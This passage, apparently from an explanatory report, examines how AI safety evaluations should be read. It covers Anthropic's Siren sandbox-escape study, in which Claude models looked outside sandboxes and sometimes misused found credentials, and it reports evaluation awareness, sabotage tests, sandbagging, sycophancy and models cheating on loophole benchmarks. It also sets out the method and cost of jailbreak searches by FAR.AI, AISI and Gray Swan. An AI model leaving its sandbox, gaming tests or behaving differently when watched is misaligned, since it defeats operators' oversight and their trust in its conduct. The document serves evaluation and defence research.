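| Taking over a troubled conversation from an older model | 91% | 73% | 36% |

Anthropic has since released newer generations of Claude, so these figures don't describe its current models, but they are still useful for comparing the tests. On single messages, Opus 4.1 looks almost as safe as its successor, Opus 4.5, so a buyer who saw only those results would have had little reason to upgrade. In conversations, Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately in 44% of scenarios, compared with 14% for Opus 4.5.

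Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, which could explain part of the gap between the first two rows. If every reply had an independent 98.6% chance of being appropriate, eleven replies would all be appropriate about 86% of the time (0.986¹¹ ≈ 0.86), which matches the result for Opus 4.5. But the same calculation gives about 19 replies for Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for Opus 4.1. If the models faced conversations of similar length, something besides repeated chances must have lowered the scores.

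The grading standard may be one such factor. The conversation test checks whether Claude refuses or shares too much, but also whether it asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Its scenarios also vary in severity, whereas the 98.6% covers only clear risk. The drop from 98.6% to 86% therefore can't be attributed to conversation length alone. To isolate the effect of length, testers would have to grade similar cases by the same standard at the first message and at a later one, such as the tenth.

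For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and asked each model to continue from the middle. The model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. The test measures whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes but, Anthropic says, not how likely a new conversation is to go well. Anthropic calls this test harder, yet Opus 4.5 did slightly better on it than on the ordinary conversation test, so the percentages are not on a common scale of difficulty.

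Anthropic ran all these tests without Claude's system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. Claude.ai also has a classifier that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with links to crisis services. The figures therefore describe the tendencies of the model and not the full product, which may do better, and they don't measure whether anyone got help.

The same post reports two tests of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, whose results differ even more sharply. In simulated conversations lasting dozens of exchanges, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic placed models in the middle of older conversations that might already have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for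 Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks the low score partly reflects its decision to make Opus 4.5 push back less, since frequent pushback can annoy users. The claim that Opus 4.5 is less sycophantic is therefore well supported only for conversations it conducts from the start, not for those that have already gone wrong.

### Who grades the answers

Searching a response for an apology isn't enough to judge whether it is appropriate, so developers often use AI models as graders. Anthropic recommends comparing a grader's decisions with those of human experts, reporting how often they agree, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests splitting a judgement into separate pass-or-fail questions. A model that grades itself or a closely related model may overlook faults they share, so researchers should consider using a different model as the grader.

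Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If experts pass 95 of 100 responses, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time and catches none of the failures. It is more informative to report two numbers: *s*, the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *f*, the share of good responses that it wrongly fails. If the true failure rate is *t*, the grader will report:

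m = s·t + f·(1 − t)

If the true failure rate is 1%, a grader that catches 90% of failures but wrongly fails 3% of good responses will report a rate of about 3.9%, and roughly three-quarters of the failures it reports will be false alarms. If human checks have established the share of failures the grader catches (*s*) and the share of good responses it wrongly fails (*f*), testers can calculate the true rate (*t*) from the reported rate (*m*) as t = (m − f)/(s − f).

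*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of them and found that every flag was wrong. The researchers had no confirmed cases of sabotage, so they couldn't easily tune the grader, and it would be hard to know how much real sabotage it would miss.

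### Contamination and sample size

Contamination occurs when a model has already encountered the test, or a close description of it, in training. A good score may then reflect memory. To avoid this, developers can keep some questions private or choose models older than the test. In experiments on training Claude to behave better, Anthropic used two models whose initial training took place before it published a well-known test scenario, so the models couldn't have learned about the scenario from that publication.

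Small samples create a simpler problem. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message tests and at least 100 for complex conversations. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points for a score of 98.6% on 1,000 items, and nearly 7 points for a score of 86% on 100 conversations. With only 100 conversations, the 8-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance, although testing both on identical scenarios would give a more precise comparison. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 is much larger, too large to plausibly be due to chance.

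An evaluation can produce many more scores than it has distinct scenarios. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a free tool for testing how models behave, two AI "auditors" each ran 181 scenarios on every model, and judges from three companies scored every transcript. This produced 1,086 scores per model (181 × 2 × 3). The extra judges reduce dependence on one grader's quirks, but the scores still cover only 181 distinct scenarios.

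### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave differently, much as people check their mirrors more often during a driving test. If this evaluation awareness does affect the model's behaviour, even a large and carefully graded test can have poor external validity.

Souly and colleagues measured two kinds of evaluation awareness: unprompted, where a model mentions a possible test in its reasoning or answer without being asked, and prompted, where it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. The models played a research assistant at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage its safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

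When the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage tests from ordinary use, although it might seem less aware on the earlier evidence. A model that rarely mentions being tested can therefore still be good at recognising tests.

The study traces models' awareness of being tested to two sources. The environment may look fake, for example because a simulated tool returns implausible results, or the task itself may be suspicious, such as when an assistant suddenly has the power to alter its own successor. Testers can fix the environment, but they may need the suspicious task to observe the behaviour at all. The test can still be fair if a model would be equally suspicious of the task in real use.

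To improve the environment, the AISI team examined how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exchanges data with the company's servers, and built a close imitation. The team then ran ordinary tasks from AISI's own work through it. When models compared these transcripts with records of real use, the best model was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Models still recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily, which suggests that the remaining clues were mostly in the tasks.

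Anthropic used a related approach in Petri 2.0. In Petri, one AI model plays the user and the surroundings of the model under test. The new version adds a classifier that checks each of the first model's moves and requests a rewrite if the move looks unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the scenarios by hand, adding names, places and background. For Claude models, the classifier alone reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

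These reductions are in the awareness that models state openly. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too, but it had no concrete evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested, apparently because the temptations now appeared later and amid more ordinary material, so some models missed or ignored them. A more realistic test can therefore produce better scores without showing that a model resists temptation.

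Removing every clue from a test environment is difficult. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent in an isolated environment identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

### Why reassuring results lose more

A clean result reduces suspicion only if the test would probably have caught a bad model. Redwood Research made this argument about developers' pre-release assessments. For a test to be that reliable, the model must be unable to evade detection, and training must not have made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

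Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. A model without the tendency fails a safety test by accident 1% of the time. The table shows the chance that the model is dangerous after one test result, depending on how often the test catches dangerous models.

| Result | Test catches 90% | Test catches 10%, because most dangerous models recognise it |
|---|---|---|
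| Pass | 2% | 19% |
| Fail | 96% | 71% |

If dangerous models usually recognise the test, a pass barely changes the estimated probability that a model is dangerous, while a fail still raises it a great deal. A model can fake good behaviour for testers, but it has less obvious reason to fake bad behaviour. Capability tests have a similar asymmetry, because a model can hide a skill by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, but can't demonstrate one it lacks.

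The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Broad tests can miss problems for other reasons. Anthropic deliberately trained one model to be misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developer did not intend, and the model still looked largely normal on broad safety evaluations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

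The asymmetry has exceptions, because a model that takes a scenario for a game might break a rule it would follow if it thought the stakes were real. The result would then overstate the danger. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Rahilly said other Anthropic experiments suggested that Claude may respect limits better when it takes a situation as real.

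### The Siren study

O'Rahilly and Darya Kaviani developed Siren, which Anthropic published on 24 November 2026. It tests whether an agent will leave its sandbox when it can. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes 26 sandboxes built with five common tools. Each has a flaw that is easy to find, so the result depends more on whether Claude chooses to exploit it than on Claude's skill.

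Claude receives a routine maintenance task in a sandbox. The task is sometimes impossible to complete from inside, and something useful, such as a password, lies outside. Added text urges Claude to search everywhere or stresses that the work is urgent, but never permits it to leave. If Claude gets out, it enters a second sandbox with no connection to the real world. Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios on six models, without the protections of its commercial products.

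The four newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. In 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in ways that no reasonable reading of the task would permit. That rate was 12.7% for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

News reports often gave only one of these measures or confused them. The Russian report describes 0.6–1.6% as the rate at which the newest models tried to escape, although that figure covers only misuse. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) uses the same figures for how often models "went rogue", but also reproduces Anthropic's summary, which gives the higher range. Whether looking outside counts as a failure depends on the claim. An operator worried about stolen passwords might care mainly about misuse, but one who has promised customers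 that an agent can't see their files would also have to count looking.

Anthropic then tried several ways of keeping Claude inside:

| What Anthropic added | Result for the four newest models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21–32% looked or reached outside, 0.6–1.6% misused what they found |
| A description of the sandbox and six rules | About 2% or less went outside |
| A tool for reporting flaws and another for seeing earlier reports | 1.1–10% went outside |
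| The rules, the reporting tools and a filter on commands | 0% misused what they found |

The six rules include a ban on reading the host computer's files outside the workspace. They also require Claude to stop and notify someone if a task needs access it doesn't have. The rules worked less well on Mythos 5, which still went outside the workspace in nearly a quarter of scenarios, so an operator can't assume that the same instructions would restrain every model.

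The filter belongs to Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action against what the user asked for. It blocked the first command towards the bait in 96–100% of the recorded misuse episodes. But the researchers tuned it on those same episodes, so these rates probably overstate its performance. They also tested only terminal commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass the filter. With all the measures in place, two models completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks that they could have done from inside.

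The improvement between older and newer models is hard to interpret. Anthropic had added examples of correct behaviour to the newer models' training, which O'Rahilly considers a possible main reason for the change. But the newest models also raised the possibility of a test in 43–67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Clubic reports that the researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from training or from suspicion of a test.

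### Which figure describes deployment

None of the Siren percentages estimates how often Claude leaves a sandbox in ordinary use. Anthropic has said that the rates aren't probabilities for real use, according to El Balad's *أنثروبيك تنصب فخا لعملاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*. For an agent to leave a sandbox in use, three things have to happen:

P(leaves) = P(usable flaw) × P(temptation, given a flaw) × P(leaves, given both)

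Every Siren scenario includes a flaw and a temptation, so Siren estimates only the last term, the rate of escape when both are present. If one working session in 10,000 had a usable flaw, and one in ten of those had a comparable temptation, a rate of 2% would mean two escapes in every ten million sessions, and a rate of 30% would mean thirty. The first two inputs are invented, and an operator would have to estimate them from its own systems.

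For the last term, the right figure depends on how the operator sets up the agent. About 2% is closer if the operator uses one of the newest models and its instructions describe the sandbox and the rules, and 21–32% is closer if they mention neither. Either figure could be wrong for a particular workplace, because the wording of the temptations matters. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about searching widely and about permissions may have been much of the reason agents reached outside the sandbox. Agents might leave it less often if they never receive such encouragement, and more often if a user keeps demanding results.

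The finding that stated rules reduce escapes probably generalises better than either escape rate, because Anthropic changed the instructions and compared the results within the same test. The finding would be stronger if models were equally likely to suspect a test with and without the rules. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that Anthropic is adding Siren to its checks before release. If the company also trains future models on similar scenarios, it will need new ones to tell whether the models have learned to respect boundaries or only to recognise this kind of trap.

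## Red-teaming and what a failed attack shows

Red-teaming usually involves at least one human attacker, whereas Siren involves none. A successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the result depends on how skilled the red-teamers were, how long they tried and what they counted as a success.

### Setting up an exercise

The organiser first decides who attacks. The UK's AISI uses its own specialists. In May 2026 The New York Times described four of them trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used software to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. Apart from senior leaders, the institute's staff earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many gave up far better pay at AI companies.

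The security company Gray Swan relies on a crowd as well as automated attacks. More than 23,000 people have attacked AI models on its Arena platform. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiles one of them, a 23-year-old security engineer who began for fun. In almost a year, he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, an average of less than $10 each. A crowd tries a wide range of ideas, but people are unlikely to spend weeks on a single hard target for that pay. A criminal group or a hostile state might be willing to fund that work.

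A red team's results depend as much on its access to the model as on its skill. Some testers use a model as any customer would, with the developer's filters running. Others get early access or technical details. AISI tests some models before release, but developers don't tell it how they trained the models. People who attack an open-weight model can alter the model itself. In a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that developers had made much less progress against such attackers. According to a summary of the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

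The organiser also has to define success. Getting a model to write one offensive sentence is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, which works repeatedly on harmful requests of a given kind. Someone trying to build a weapon would need answers to many questions, so one lucky answer would be of limited use. This difference is partly why social media posts can make a model look easy to break while its developer reports that it is robust.

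Testers report how well a safeguard held in three main ways:

| Measure | What it reports | What can change it while the safeguard stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, that succeed | The number of attempts, the choice of requests and the grader |
| Expert time | The hours that skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak | The team's skill, its tools and its luck |
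| Cost | The money an attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak | The price of queries, the attacker's software and the definition of "universal" |

### Attack success rates and Gray Swan's tracker

Like a refusal rate, an attack success rate depends on the number of attempts. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025). In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. If the ten attempts were independent, each would succeed about 6.7% of the time (1 − 0.5^(1/10)).

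Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks that cover misuse, safeguards and agent behaviour. One of them measures how often prompt injection compromises a model within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is 41 times as high. If attacks were independent, each would succeed about 0.16% of the time against Argon and 17% of the time against Nemotron, a ratio of more than 100.

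The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Repeated attempts and longer conversations can change how models rank as well as their scores. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over several. The difference between the two success rates ranged from about 35 percentage points in one direction, for Amazon's Nova Lite, to about 55 in the other, for Gemini 3 Pro.

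The tracker doesn't support a single ranking of developers. Google's models did best on prompt injection, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of tests of whether agents exploit loopholes to score well, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also concludes that results depend heavily on the type of test.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. NVIDIA helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, though the poor result for its model is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan publishes results under a licence that lets others examine them.

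### Expert time

AISI has broken every system it has tested, but its red team has taken longer to break newer models. Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, in which the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models.

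The time needed to get past safeguards varies by subject as well as by model. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that reports only the biological result can therefore mislead readers about the model as a whole, even though the result is accurate. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

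Davies attributes the improvement mainly to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more secure.

Most recently, The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because the models differed, the subject may have differed too, and hacking tips may be easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

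Davies himself calls time a rough metric. The 10-minute result came from an attack that was already public, so it mostly shows how quickly the team could try something it knew. As the team builds better tools, it should break the same safeguard faster. Most of these figures also describe one team's attempt on one model, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between five hours and seven is luck.

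### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI security organisation in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares models' robustness in dollars. The researchers ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four developers. They built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to a model's replies.

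Each attack is a template that can hold many harmful requests. The researchers wrote 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half of a domain's eight requests, they tried it on another 24, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on the full 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

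| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The failed attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are stronger evidence of good safeguards because the same attacks succeeded hundreds of times against other models. If FAR.AI had tested only those two models, readers couldn't have known whether the attacks failed because the safeguards were strong or because the attacks were weak.

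A refusal test would have missed most of this difference. The researchers also sent all 360 requests without any attack, ten times each. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them, Grok 4.5 answered 15, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, so those two look equally safe on this test.

Newer models weren't always more robust. Grok 4.5 resisted all the attacks on biological requests, including ten that had been universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models with no universal jailbreaks, also had none. The table shows how the models performed in July 2026, and all four developers have since released newer ones.

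Filters may explain part of the pattern. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all 360 requests before the model generated anything, even without an attack. Gemini's service blocked nearly all biological requests, and no attack in the study was universal for biology there. It blocked no cyber requests, and the attacks succeeded in that domain. But GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through almost all chemical requests and the model still resisted the attacks, so blocking requests at the outset isn't the only defence that works.

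The comparison used only harmful requests, so it did not measure how often harmless requests are refused. Anthropic says it set Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block more borderline requests than earlier models' filters did, and that this also blocks some harmless work.

### How reliable the counts and costs are

Three AI graders scored each response for compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three. The researchers checked the graders against people's judgements of 600 responses. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

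The second error makes the test for "universal" stricter than it looks. If those averages applied to every attack, one that actually worked on a share *t* of requests would appear to work on 0.764*t* + 0.023(1 − *t*), which reaches 75% only when *t* is about 98%. Hundreds of attacks did pass, so the graders probably miss fewer successes when an attack works very well, but some attacks that worked on 80% or 90% of requests may not have counted as universal.

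This is unlikely to explain the difference between models. People also checked 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successful attacks among them. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which is the larger gap. The results therefore show how often safeguards failed to stop an answer, but not how much the answer would have helped.

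The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the amount spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The $14,200 figure instead comes from a model of a careful attacker, who tries each attack on a few requests, pays for a full check only if it looks promising, and stops at the first one that proves reliable. For that attacker, Grok 4.5 costs $102–206 to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro $307–581, depending on the domain. In biology, where the search found nothing, both cost more than $14,200. Outside biology, the same attacker would have to spend at least 69–139 times as much to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as to break Grok, and at least 24–46 times as much as to break Gemini.

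The choice of method also affects individual results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24, which appears to be a simple average. The careful attacker would pay $206. When the researchers varied the settings of their attacker model, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

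The bound is the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it seems to reflect how far the researchers searched more than how strong each safeguard was. Breaking Claude Fable 5 by this method might cost $15,000 or $15 million.

### What no successes in 1,000 attacks shows

Suppose that each random attack has the same probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak for a given model. The chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

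(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3% per attack. If the true rate were higher, a search of this size would have found at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time. The rule of three gives the same bound (3/1,000) because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

That sounds reassuring until somebody keeps trying. If *p* were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in another 1,000 random attacks would be:

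1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95

Zero successes in 1,000 attacks can't rule out a model that would almost certainly be broken by at least one of the next 1,000. The result also fits a model that no attack of this kind could break, and one with a *p* of 0.01%, for which another 1,000 attacks would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and if FAR.AI's sample was typical of its 100 million possible attacks, 0.3% of them would be 300,000 such jailbreaks.

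Similarly, the $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers would pay less. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need 333 attempts on average, but about a quarter of attackers would succeed within the first 100 and spend no more than about $4,300.

### Attackers who choose their attacks

The calculation assumes that attackers choose attacks at random, which real attackers have no reason to do. In FAR.AI's own results, random attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.8% of the time. At that rate, 500 more attacks would have produced about nine universal jailbreaks, but the red-teamer's 500 produced 231. For Grok 4.5, 500 attacks at the random rate would have produced about 32, and the red-teamer got 385. Because *p* depends on how attackers choose their attacks as well as on the model, a bound for random attacks doesn't apply to skilled ones.

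The red-teamer's 500 attacks also failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate of attacks chosen in that way. But the bound only covers attacks chosen by one person, who had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any model. A real attacker could drop whatever failed and concentrate on whatever came close. Each attempt would then depend on earlier ones, and its chance of success could rise as the attacker learned. Fixed attacks that fail, however many there are, don't put a statistical limit on an adaptive attacker's chance of success.

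FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses because they cost more to run, though it notes that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. AISI's work gives some idea of the difference. In May 2026, its team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Within about two months, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed attacks and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible, since the attackers, the methods and perhaps the definitions of success differed.

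Skilled attackers may also need far less money than the $14,200 implied by the random search. At the top of AISI's pay scale, and assuming 1,800 working hours a year, seven hours of a red-teamer's time costs about $760. That excludes computing and the years it takes to develop the skill, and the seven-hour model wasn't one of FAR.AI's four.

An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on 60% of a domain's requests would not count in FAR.AI's table, but it could be enough for someone with a few specific questions.

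A failed attack is better evidence that a system is secure when the attackers could adapt, had plenty of time and had broken similar systems before. A failure by AISI's team would be notable because the team has broken every system it has tested so far. Even then, it would show only that the team couldn't break that version of the system in the time it had.

### What a higher cost buys

How long it takes to break a model matters even if every model can be broken. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours is out of reach for many people who could have copied a 10-minute one from a website, though the extra difficulty may not stop a state.

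A longer search also gives the developer more chances to detect the attacker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer detects one in every 100 attempted attacks and closes the account. At Grok 4.5's rate of success for random attacks, an attacker needs about 16 attempts on average and has an 85% chance of making that many undetected (0.99^16). At a success rate of 0.3%, the attacker needs 333 attempts on average and has less than a 4% chance of making them all undetected. An attacker could open new accounts, but the example shows how safeguards that are harder to break can make account monitoring more effective.

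The benefit is limited because whoever finds a universal jailbreak can publish it. Until the developer fixes the flaw, everyone else can then use the jailbreak without the work of finding it. Developers can shorten this period if they hear about jailbreaks early and act on them, as AISI says companies do with its findings. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors are less positive in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They write that developers listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

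Attackers may also use a model with weaker safeguards instead. Defenders' progress may not last. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders have improved, and he expects determined adversaries to do the same.

### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Disputes about how serious a jailbreak is are partly about what to measure. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, an assessor gives each jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3.

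Two of the scores measure severity. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with other available models and tools. A score of 3 means the jailbroken model can do about as much as it could with no safeguards. Capability scope is how widely the jailbreak works. A jailbreak scores 0 if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

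The other two scores measure likelihood. Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce it. The assessor combines all four scores into a rating from low to critical.

Capability gain has the most influence and limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction. For example, criminals can already pay a service to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. If a jailbreak gets a model to do the same thing but no better, it scores 0 for capability gain, even if it is simple and works every time. The Forum doesn't treat a jailbreak that scores 0 as harmless, and developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

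The score for the same jailbreak can therefore change over time, even if the model's behaviour does not. Anthropic gives an example in an earlier draft scale of its own, which has four similar measures. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw. Today every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

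Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the calculated rating, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but not lower it. A company that grades its own failures may be tempted to lower the result. This rule guards against that, although the company could still choose low scores at the start.

Nobody can yet use the Forum's scale to grade the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found. Only some of them concern cyberattacks. Those took little effort to find on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests a high score for ease of discovery, but FAR.AI didn't test whether the answers were accurate or better than what an attacker could get elsewhere. Without those tests, nobody can score capability gain, which affects the final rating most. Business Standard reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 of the scale on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against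 relying on the scale until then.

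## Whether blocking requests reduces harm

Uplift is how much more people can do with an AI system's help than without it. Blocking an answer that would have given no uplift prevents no harm, so counting blocked requests doesn't measure how much harm a safeguard prevents.

### Measuring uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

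uplift ratio = performance with AI / performance without AI

The people without AI should still have search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools. Otherwise the measured benefit of AI would include help that anyone can find in a library. A ratio of 1 means that people do equally well with and without AI, and a ratio of 5 means that they do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system has made someone dangerous who otherwise would not be.

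A high ratio can come with little added harm. An AI that raises the success rate from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10 but adds only nine successes per thousand attempts, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2 and adds 400. The ratio is good for spotting new abilities, but estimating harm requires the difference between the two rates.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone on the same tasks. If it does as well alone as with a person, the person's skill no longer limits what they can achieve, because they could hand over the whole task. A trial in which people use the AI clumsily would then understate the danger.

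Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Success on the safer task may not predict success on the dangerous one, and nobody can check this directly.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A pre-mitigation test examines a model before its developer applies safeguards, and a post-mitigation test examines it afterwards. Together with a baseline for people who have no AI, they show what share of the uplift the safeguards remove:

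share removed = (harm_pre − harm_post) / (harm_pre − harm_none)

A good post-mitigation result alone could mean that the safeguards work or that the model contains little dangerous knowledge. The difference matters if someone later breaks the safeguards or steals the model. A pre-mitigation result alone shows how bad such a breach or theft would be, but not how likely the safeguards are to hold.

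Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most companies reported test results for their models either with safeguards or without them, but not both. To show what this can hide, they tested four models that are now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger filters. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

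A jailbreak for OpenAI's o1 would have been more useful to an attacker than one for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though both complied with less than 15% of the dangerous requests and so looked about equally safe. On the chemistry questions, o1 answered 70–75% correctly and Gemini only about 45%. GPT-4o had about as much knowledge as o1 but complied with half of the dangerous requests, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would not have shown.

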